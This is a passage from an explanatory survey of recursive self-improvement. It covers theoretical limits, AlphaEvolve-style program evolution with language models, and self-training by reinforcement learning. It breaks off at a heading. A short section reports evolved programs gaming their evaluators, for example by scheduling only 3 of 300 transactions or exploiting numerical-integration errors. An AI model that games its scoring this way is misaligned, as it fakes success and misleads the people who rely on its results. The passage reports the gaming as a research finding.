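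There are also structural reasons for doubt. A model's weights are far too large for it to read at once, and Zhang and colleagues found no established evidence that deployed models can inspect or control their own weights. A standard network can also perform only a limited number of sequential computations in one pass. Writing out intermediate steps eases that limit, but the model is then working on its own text, not on the process that produces it.

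A language model alone seems to fall short of this strict definition. The answer is less clear for an agent with a computer. It could run a copy of its own model on a test and look at the result, which is often more reliable than predicting it. If it could also retrain the copy, it would have a rough version of all four properties through ordinary files and programs. Whether that counts as introspection or outside help depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

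Attempts at self-improvement may also level off for reasons other than a missing self-model. Zhang and colleagues themselves mention two: models judge their own errors unreliably, and repeated training on generated text makes the data less varied. They also say their survey was not designed to test the theory. An experiment could test it by giving agents different amounts of access to their own workings while keeping the evaluator the same.

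### Arguments that self-improvement is impossible

Yampolskiy collected several arguments that recursive self-improvement is impossible or severely limited. In one of them, Matt Mahoney modelled self-improvement as a sequence of programs, each of which outputs the next. A program's algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The first program and the number *n* are enough to describe the *n*th program, so complexity grows at most as log *n*, which adds about 30 bits over a billion rounds of improvement.

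Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge. But algorithmic complexity doesn't measure how much computation a program saves. The rules of chess fit in a few pages and determine the result of every endgame position, so a complete table of endgames with few pieces has low complexity. Sunehag uses this example to show that a table with low complexity can still take enormous computation to produce. An engine that has the table can look up results it could not otherwise work out in time. Mahoney's bound also assumes a closed system, but a system that runs experiments or receives test results can take in new information.

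Mahoney's definition is also easy to meet, because each version must do better than the last at its goal but need not be better at producing the next version. If the goal is to print large numbers, a series of programs that print ever larger ones would qualify. Mahoney called his own example "rather trivial" when announcing it in *A model of RSI* in 2008. In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, he guessed that the shortest program that could improve itself non-trivially might have the complexity of the hardware or programming language plus that of a model of the environment, which he could not estimate.

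Löb's theorem is a more serious obstacle for machines that rely on proof. Under the theorem, a set of axioms that proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true" must also prove the statement itself. A system that proved this conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones, and would be inconsistent. As a result, a machine considering a successor that acts on proofs from the same axioms cannot prove in general that those proofs will be reliable.

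Schmidhuber's theorem still holds, because it applies only once the machine has found a proof. But Löb's obstacle may make proofs scarce for the most ambitious rewrites, those that replace the proof searcher. It is less of a problem for narrow changes. To prove that a faster subroutine always gives the same output, a machine does not need to show that everything its successor might prove is true.

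Yampolskiy also mentions the procrastination paradox, in which a system delays a useful change forever because making it later looks just as good. Schmidhuber's machine usually loses reward by waiting, so it has a reason to act. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem that lets the machine switch once it has proved that switching is no worse.

A system may also be too complex to understand itself. A squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain, and a program that needs all its memory to model itself has none left for the results. Kleene's theorem shows that self-description need not lead to an endless series of models inside models. Full self-simulation is still slow, since simulating a step usually takes more than one step. But a program can often improve one part at a time, which requires understanding only that part and how the other parts use it.

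Yampolskiy's most general argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The original program did the rewriting, so it could solve the problem after all. Hence a program that can build a better one must already have been as capable as the one it builds.

This is correct if "can solve" means solving the problem eventually, with unlimited time and no new information. It does not follow that the original program could afford the solution. Sunehag gives an example in which a row of cells each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds the value of its right-hand neighbour, with 1 + 1 = 0. To find the value of one cell after 1,024 steps, a direct simulation needs 524,800 updates. But most of the terms cancel, and after any power of two steps the answer depends on only two of the starting cells:

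$$a_i(2^n) = a_i(0) \oplus a_{i+2^n}(0)$$

A program that discovers this shortcut can scan about a thousand cells and add two of them. It can't compute anything the old version couldn't, but only the new version can get the answer within 10,000 operations. If finding the shortcut took five million operations, the program would save that many over ten predictions.

In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy argues that greater speed would raise a system's measured intelligence, because most intelligence tests are timed. By that measure, a program can build a successor more intelligent than itself. In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018), Wang shows that computable, efficient recursive self-improvement exists in a restricted formal model. In simulations, running time grew logarithmically with the number of candidates. This efficiency depends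 on the model's restrictions, because the no-free-lunch theorems rule out such an advantage across all possible objectives.

A Gödel machine can therefore cross a valley of any width or depth if it can prove that doing so is worthwhile, and it gets stuck when it cannot find such a proof. It needs at least a correct set of axioms, a proof checker and a routine that tries every short program. Its search time doubles with each bit of the proof technique it needs, not counting bits that earlier successes have already supplied.

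## AlphaEvolve and language models that propose program changes

A Gödel machine may never find the proof it needs to change itself. A simpler system can run each changed program and keep it if it scores better, as evolutionary methods do. But most random changes to a program stop it from running, so many researchers use a language model to propose the changes, because it has learned from human code which edits belong together. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in May 2025.

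### Moves that change many lines together

Suppose one function in a program saves data in a slow format and another reads it. Switching only one function to a faster format breaks the program, but switching both speeds it up, as in the two-bit trap. If each change requires 20 particular characters, chosen from about 100 possible characters, random typing gets both changes right about once in 10<sup>80</sup> attempts. A language model might do it within a few attempts, because programmers normally make the two changes together.

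A language model can in principle write any program in one step, so escaping a local optimum depends on how likely the model is to propose an improvement. If that probability is one in a million and the search is limited to thousands of proposals, the search is stuck in practice. Heavy-tailed mutation also makes occasional large changes, but their content is random.

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in 2024. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines, needed millions of proposals and did no better with larger models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newer system edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of proposals and benefits from stronger models.

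### AlphaEvolve's loop

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions and any background the user has provided.
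3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and the text to replace it with. The original version used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator. It can use easy tests first, so that bad programs fail cheaply.
5. It adds promising programs to the database with their scores.

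One published prompt requires the model to keep its edits consistent with each other. For example, if an edit refers to a new setting, another edit must create that setting.

AlphaEvolve's database combines two methods to preserve variety. In an island model, separate subpopulations evolve mostly on their own, so one successful program does not immediately displace all the others. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each type, where types might be defined by length or complexity. A program can therefore become a parent without being the best overall.

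Most of the improver stays fixed. AlphaEvolve can evolve some of the instructions in its prompts, but it does not change the model's weights, the evaluator or the rules of the database.

### Matrix multiplication and the ablations

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. The method can also be applied to blocks of larger matrices, and the savings grow with the size of the matrix. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five rounds use about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

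AlphaEvolve found the method with 48 multiplications by improving a program that searches for such methods. It started from a standard program that uses gradient descent, and changed the optimiser, the starting values and the loss over 15 mutations. Some changes added random noise that fades to zero during the run, much as in simulated annealing. The language model was therefore adding known ways of escaping local optima to the search program.

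Novikov and colleagues then removed parts of AlphaEvolve to see which ones mattered, a test that researchers call ablation. For matrix multiplication, they tried five reduced versions:

- no evolution, so that the model always received the initial program;
- no background information in the prompt;
- no evolution of the prompt's instructions;
- edits to the loss function only;
- one small language model instead of the mixture.

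All five ablated versions did worse than the full system, as did the first two on a second problem involving sphere packing. Novikov and colleagues ran each version three times and plotted the results on a combined score. They call each part's contribution significant but do not quantify it, so we cannot reliably rank the parts from these ablations.

The version without evolution is also a weak baseline. It could not build on its own successes, and repeatedly editing the same simple program may work less well than writing new programs.

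### Results on 67 mathematical problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most, beat it on several and fell short of it on others. For instance, it had already raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

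For most problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, rather than evolving the object directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, so one slow call to the language model could lead to millions of fast tests. Programs that explored widely tended to do well early, and programs that made fine adjustments did well later.

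Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching among programs may also avoid many local optima. A search that adds and removes links in a network can get stuck at any of a huge number of irregular networks. Few of these can be generated by a short program, whereas the best network is often regular and easy to describe. This cannot explain every success, because some of the best objects AlphaEvolve found were highly irregular.

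AlphaEvolve needed help on some problems, such as finding good difference bases. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. Its score is its size squared, divided by *n*, and lower is better. For example, the set {0, 1, 4, 6} works for *n* = 6 and scores 16/6, or about 2.667. AlphaEvolve could not beat the best known score of 2.6571 alone, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for a known family of sets.

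In another case, AlphaEvolve searched for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite geometry such that every point of the geometry lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a plane with *q*² points, where *q* is a square, AlphaEvolve's sets at first left out only about *q* log *q* points. When the researchers told it that leaving out about *q*<sup>3/2</sup> was possible, without explaining how, it immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the known result.

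AlphaEvolve also stopped too early on a problem about how closely a certain kind of function can resemble a flat block. A short run raised the best known bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962, and other researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient methods. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it found gradient methods too and reached 0.961. A search that has stopped improving may therefore improve again if it runs longer, but Georgiev and colleagues might not have continued without the rival result.

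The scoring rule also affected how easily AlphaEvolve could improve its solutions. One task was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. The number of touching pairs doesn't change when two cylinders move closer without touching, so under that score much of the landscape is flat. A score based on distances worked better and faster because it improves as the cylinders get closer, which guides the search.

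### Faster training for Gemini

Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to code that Google uses to train its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for splitting up the matrices in one important kernel, a small program that performs one heavy computation on a chip. The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve did in days work that had taken engineers several months.

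Gemini models proposed the changes, so the system had improved part of the process that produces its own successors. But this is a weak form of recursive self-improvement, because the faster kernel produces the same model slightly sooner, and that model is no better at finding the next improvement. The speedup is closer to Yampolskiy's example of buying more memory than to inventing a new kind of memory.

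The gain is also hard to repeat. The figures imply that this kernel took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a saving of 1 per cent equals about a day and a half of ordinary progress. Google could use the saving to train a slightly better model, but Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that each round of feedback takes months.

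### Comparisons at equal budget

If a language model can already write a good program in one attempt, evolution may add little. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, and compared it with two simpler methods:

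- Independent sampling asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best.
- Sequential sampling also shows the model some earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran successfully, whatever their scores.

Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so chance may have affected these counts. On the spheres in 11 dimensions, the best of these methods reached 438, while AlphaEvolve reached 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so this gap does not show that its method of evolution was better.

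*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier comparisons had often favoured evolution. Researchers usually give each method the same number of proposals, but an evolutionary prompt is longer because it contains earlier programs. In 600 runs of three open systems on five tasks, one evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens (pieces of text) as one independent sample. The table shows how far evolution's best score exceeded that of independent sampling, as a range across the three systems.

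| Task | Advantage with equal proposals | Advantage with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Planning data transfers | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Scheduling transactions | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling language models | 0% | 0% |

The Heilbronn problem is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think evolution helps on this problem because editing a good program keeps producing gains over many steps. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good.

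These results may understate what evolution can do. The comparison stopped when the independent samples ran out, at which point evolution was still improving and sampling had nearly levelled off. The main runs also used a small model, GPT-5-mini, and the size of evolution's advantage varied with the model.

One test, however, favored evolution over repeated prompting. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. With 64 proposals per run, evolution kept finding improvements, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few attempts. But the comparison matched the number of proposals, not tokens, so evolution may have used more computation.

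The number of separate runs can also change which system looks best. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved and colleagues varied how they split a fixed budget between more runs and longer ones. On one task, the system that ranked worst with a single run ranked best with forty. One long run is therefore weak evidence of which method is better at getting past local optima.

### Exploits and repetition

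A search can also raise its score without solving the task. In Oved and colleagues' scheduling task, one program scored five times as high as the baseline by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions. In one run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit. When they counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the advantage fell to the 2 to 4 per cent in the table. Georgiev and colleagues saw similar exploits, including a function that received an impossibly high score because of errors in numerical integration.

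Language models may also propose the same few ideas repeatedly. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, whatever its effect. In 87 per cent of these sequences, more than 93 per cent of the mutations produced a program structure that had already appeared. Most of the remaining variation came from swapping details, such as "left" for "right". Random mutation of the same programs did not converge in a comparable way.

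The model can therefore make a large, well-coordinated change but still be poor at accumulating the neutral changes that bring new mutations within reach. However, Gurkan and colleagues used a very small programming language for controlling a simulated agent, and generally showed the model only the current program. AlphaEvolve's prompts contain several programs, which may reduce the repetition.

Weaker, cheaper models can add variety. In Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheap ones. On one simple problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but beat the best published result for a few dollars. On Nikodym sets, however, it never found the most elaborate constructions.

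### Evolution, the model or the choice of search space

Gideoni and colleagues' strongest evidence concerns the search space. On a problem from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve and all three methods they tested lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement almost 20 times as large as the first. In this case, the earlier search had probably reached the limit of the space that people had given it, so a better search method could not have helped.

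Expert hints had a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains advice about good arrangements, but in only one of three without it. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem used it. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

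On most of the tasks tested, the model and the human choice of problem seem to have mattered more than the details of evolution. Evolution matters more when improvements build on each other, as they did on the Heilbronn problem and probably in the 15 mutations that led to the new matrix method. Nobody has published an experiment on AlphaEvolve itself that separates the effects of all three at equal cost.

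### Newer systems

Several newer systems change parts of the loop that AlphaEvolve keeps fixed. EvoX evolves its own rule for selecting parent programs, so part of its improver changes during the search. When Oved and colleagues compared systems using equal numbers of tokens, EvoX's results were at most about 6 per cent better than those of OpenEvolve, which has a fixed rule. On the Heilbronn problem, the difference was about 1 per cent. These results provide little evidence of recursive gain, at least over runs of 200 steps.

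*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system that also uses islands, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. It outperformed both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems at matched budgets.

The University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents explains that, for each proposal, AlphaEvolve's model receives one prompt and must reply without testing its edit. NVIDIA's AVO, from March 2026, replaces this single reply with a coding agent that can run the code, find out why it is slow, consult documentation and try again. The agent can pass through several broken versions before it submits a working one. Only the final version enters the database, so a valley between two stored programs need not stop the search.

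The searches in these cases got stuck when an improvement needed coordinated edits that random mutation almost never makes, when the scoring rule was flat, or when the search space contained no better answer. Language models could make the coordinated edits, but people usually had to fix the scoring rule or the search space. The simplest system that worked had a language model, an evaluator and a record of the best program so far, although the model itself is an enormous program. In Oved and colleagues' experiments, a run of 200 evolutionary proposals used about five million tokens on average. The model is no more competent after such a run, and Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next model on what the search has found.

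## Language models trained on their own correct answers

AlphaEvolve's language model proposes programs but doesn't learn from the results. Developers can instead train a model on its own correct answers, so that the model changes along with the solutions it proposes. The model answers many problems, a checker marks the answers, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. This can improve a model without new human-written solutions, but the model must already produce correct answers some of the time.

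### How the loop works

In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues described an early version, the Self-Taught Reasoner:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it reason step by step through many problems.
2. Keep the reasoning that led to correct answers.
3. For each problem it got wrong, give it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there.
4. Train the model on everything kept, and repeat.

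The model must do better than chance in the first round. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not begin improving this way even on arithmetic. When questions have only two possible answers, a guess is right half the time, so training reinforces a lot of bad reasoning.

Most current systems use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model also learns from wrong answers. In GRPO, a common version, the model answers each problem several times, often eight. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then rescales the difference, which is called the advantage. If two of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so before rescaling the correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative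 advantage less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Methods that are too rare to reinforce

If a correct method appears with probability *p* in each sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a correct method appears once in a million samples, 1,000 samples give a 0.1 per cent chance of ever reinforcing it. If an equally correct method appears once in a hundred, the chance is 99.996 per cent. The search for the rarer method is on something closer to a plateau, where small changes to the model barely change the expected reward, than in a valley surrounded by worse solutions. Suppose a single adjustable number controls the probability *p* that the model uses a method. The slope of the expected reward with respect to that number is then *p*(1 − *p*), which is about one millionth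 for the rarer method and a quarter for a method the model uses half the time.

Training can also make a correct method rarer. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 50 per cent of its answers and by method B in 1 per cent, and fails in the rest. Both methods get full reward, but A is reinforced 50 times as much because it appears 50 times as often. In a simple model with one adjustable number for each of the three outcomes, B falls to about 0.2 per cent by the time total accuracy reaches 99 per cent. This does no harm on that problem, but the model may need B to solve a different one.

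### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Researchers look for such losses with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Suppose a base model (the model before this training) solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, but its pass@256 falls from 99.7 to 50 per cent.

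Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The starting models for programming and images had already had some training beyond pretraining. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

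Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid argument for 24 of its 25 hardest solved problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

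Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model better at using solutions it already has. The base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved, and it also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did raise pass@*k* at every *k* they tested.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) had already reported a counterexample, in which Mistral's 24-billion-weight model stayed 13 to 30 points above its base at every *k* up to 128 on two sets of competition problems. Yue and colleagues used other models from the same project, so the result may depend on the base model.

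### Prolonged training

The main opposing evidence comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a method NVIDIA researchers published in 2025. Many training runs penalise the model for moving away from a fixed reference, usually the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, explains that this penalty eventually outweighs the reward, so training stalls after a few hundred steps. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model, which lets training continue for thousands of steps. Its developers reported that the trained model could solve problems the base model could not, especially reasoning puzzles unlike its usual material.

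Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their own training runs and coverage still narrowed, so the penalty cannot fully explain their result. When they added a small penalty, pass@128 was much lower.

ProRL also levelled off, after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point with 512 samples per problem instead of 16, and the model's mathematics scores began to rise again. A method that appears once in a hundred answers has a 15 per cent chance of appearing in a set of 16 samples and a 99.4 per cent chance in a set of 512. *BroRL* also showed that rare correct answers can lose probability in an update because they were not sampled, and that this effect fades as the number of samples grows. But even with 512 samples, a one-in-a-million method would appear in only about one in 2,000 sets.

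Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, offers a less favourable reading of such gains. Yang compared 20 released models, including the second version of ProRL, with the models they started from. Every answer had a limit on its length in tokens, and an answer that hit the limit counted as wrong. Yang divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is answering before the limit.
- Reliability is being right more often once finished.
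- Reach is the trained model's success on problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the starting model's success on the reverse cases.

With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82 per cent of the changes. On the problems where training had helped most at the lower limit, the trained models scored 68 per cent, while the starting models rose from 44 to 80 per cent when Yang let them write up to 64,000 tokens. For ProRL's second version, finishing accounted for the entire gain on physics. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Of the 144 physics problems that only the trained model appeared to solve, closer checking confirmed about five.

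This is a preprint by one researcher, and it doesn't settle the question for ProRL. The main physics set included only problems that a related base model could sometimes solve, which limits how large reach could be, although a second set wasn't filtered this way. Yang also tested only mathematics and physics, whereas ProRL's strongest claims are about unfamiliar puzzles.

### Gains hidden by larger losses

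A model can gain new abilities even as its pass@256 falls, because the score combines gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some problems a 7-billion-weight base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found more losses than gains.

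A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. A model that succeeds once in 256 attempts on average will fail all 256 about 37 per cent of the time. With eight attempts, as in Yang's definition of reach, a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time will fail all eight 43 per cent of the time. The same caution applies to two reports about AI agents. *KARL* (2026) describes search agents that solved tasks beyond the base model's reach, but it used only 16 attempts to sort the tasks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) examines programming tasks that the trained model solved at least once and the base model failed on every attempt.

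Chen and colleagues trace the losses to training on problems that the model can already solve. If one of eight answers is correct, the success rate is probably around one in eight, which makes pass@256 almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it concentrates the model's answers on the methods it already uses most. In one run, the share of problems with seven or eight correct answers out of eight rose from 16 to 64 per cent, so the model had little left to learn from most of the later training.

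### Why the results differ

The strongest explanation for the conflicting results is how much the base model has already learned about the subject. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that training raised pass@128 only when the base model's earlier training had included little of the task and the new training problems were at the edge of its ability. Yue and colleagues mostly tested standard mathematics and programming, which are common in base models' training data.

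Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reproduced both outcomes in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They first trained it on data in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest, then continued with GRPO. Coverage shrank when the GRPO data contained mostly common digits. With mostly rare digits, it rose at first, then fell as the network forgot the common ones. A network that started from random weights had no such loss of coverage.

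They argue that large language models behave similarly because their internal representations barely change during this kind of training. Gains on hard problems show up in pass@*k* when the subject is unfamiliar, because the model has little to forget, but forgetting can hide these gains when the subject is familiar.

The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on when it starts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to a model that had not finished its initial training on text, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school mathematics problems. When the same model was first trained on worked solutions, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable at problems it could already solve.

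### Entropy collapse

As training favours the same answers, the model's choices become less varied. Researchers measure this with entropy. If the model gives its possible next tokens probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.056. A model that is certain of every token has an entropy of zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the fall in entropy as a feedback loop in which reinforcing successes narrows the model's choices, the narrower model finds fewer new successes, and training then reinforces an even smaller set. A steep fall to a very low level is called entropy collapse.

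Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple relation between entropy and test performance *R*:

$$R = -a e^{H} + b$$

The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve to a training run. The quantity *e<sup>H</sup>* is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among, so performance rises as that number falls towards 1. With invented values of *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.6, performance is 33 per cent at an entropy of 1 and 44 per cent at 0.5. It cannot go above *b* − *a*, or 50 per cent, because entropy cannot fall below 0.

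Cui and colleagues found that entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that are already likely, and rises when it reinforces rare ones. They proposed two ways to limit the fall, both aimed at the few tokens that most strongly combine high probability with high advantage. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of a training library, KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-weight model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-weight model.

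However, the formula describes runs in which nobody controlled entropy, and in later tests entropy did not reliably predict performance. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-weight model trained with one method scored 71 per cent on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, even though its entropy fell almost to zero early on. A run with Clip-Cov dropped from 60.8 per cent to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps as its answers grew until they hit the length limit.

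Restoring random variation does not necessarily restore lost solutions either. Yue and colleagues sampled more randomly from a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's, but its pass@*k* was still lower. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models became less certain about individual tokens while their final answers became more alike, so a model can vary its wording without trying a different method.

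### Rewarding exploration and training on harder problems

Some methods reward variety directly. *T1* (2025) adds an entropy bonus to the training objective and samples answers with more randomness, and reports better reasoning as a result. This helps when the model can produce a correct method but rarely does. It helps little when the correct answer is one of millions of possibilities, because spreading probability over all of them barely raises the chance of any particular one.

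Chen and colleagues instead directed training to problems with no correct answers among eight samples. Ordinary GRPO gets nothing from such problems, but their method gives each wrong answer a reward of −1. Training then makes the failed answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers the model has not tried. Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, also gives some weight to problems that the model rarely solves and ignores those it solves often. These are its results for one 7-billion-weight model:

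| Method | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Boundary Gating | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The new method kept most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy without losing coverage. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the method's lead over the base model there amounts to three of them. On two other benchmarks, its pass@256 matched the base model's or exceeded it by only 0.2 points. Stopping after five passes through the training problems instead of 20 also avoided much of the loss in coverage.

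Hints seem less effective. Yang trained an 8-billion-weight model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and tried five ways of giving it each problem's physical set-up as a hint. The hints changed the model's behaviour during training, but Yang could not show that they improved its results on new problems without hints more than ordinary training did.

### Training on a single open problem

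Forgetting matters less if the model has only one problem to solve. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a single open problem, so the model keeps learning from its own attempts at it. The method, TTT-Discover, set records on almost all the problems its developers tried, for a few hundred dollars each. It lowered the best known upper bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem to 0.380876 and wrote GPU code that ran up to twice as fast as the previous best.

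These problems have graded scores, which make the trap less severe. In *CURIO* (2026), which tackles similar problems, a program that achieves a bound of *r* on the Erdős problem receives a reward of about 1/*r*. Lowering *r* from 0.3810 to 0.3809 raises the reward slightly, so the model can learn from the difference without beating the record. A program that breaks the problem's rules still receives no reward. Many other open problems, such as finding a proof, have no partial credit unless someone designs it.

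### Model collapse

Training on generated text can also reduce variety when no checker is involved. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before, and the text got worse with each generation, which they called model collapse. Rare material disappears first. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, a new sample of 1,000 sentences will omit it about 37 per cent of the time, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it.

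Something similar happens to numerical data. If you repeatedly fit a bell curve to 100 numbers and replace them with 100 new numbers drawn from that curve, the estimated variance shrinks by 1 per cent each round on average, so it halves after about 69 rounds.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that these experiments discard the original data at each generation, which developers have no reason to do. In a simple model of linear prediction, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its value after the first generation if new data are added to the old. They also found no collapse in experiments with language models when they kept the original text.

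Keeping the original data therefore prevents runaway decline in these settings, but it doesn't make generated text as useful as new human text. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argue that even a small share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. They call this collapse too, so the disagreement is partly about how to define collapse.

A checker removes wrong answers and so adds information that the model did not have. But it cannot bring back a correct method that the model no longer produces. Old data can help, since stored solutions remain available for training after the model stops producing them.

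### The dispute in late 2026

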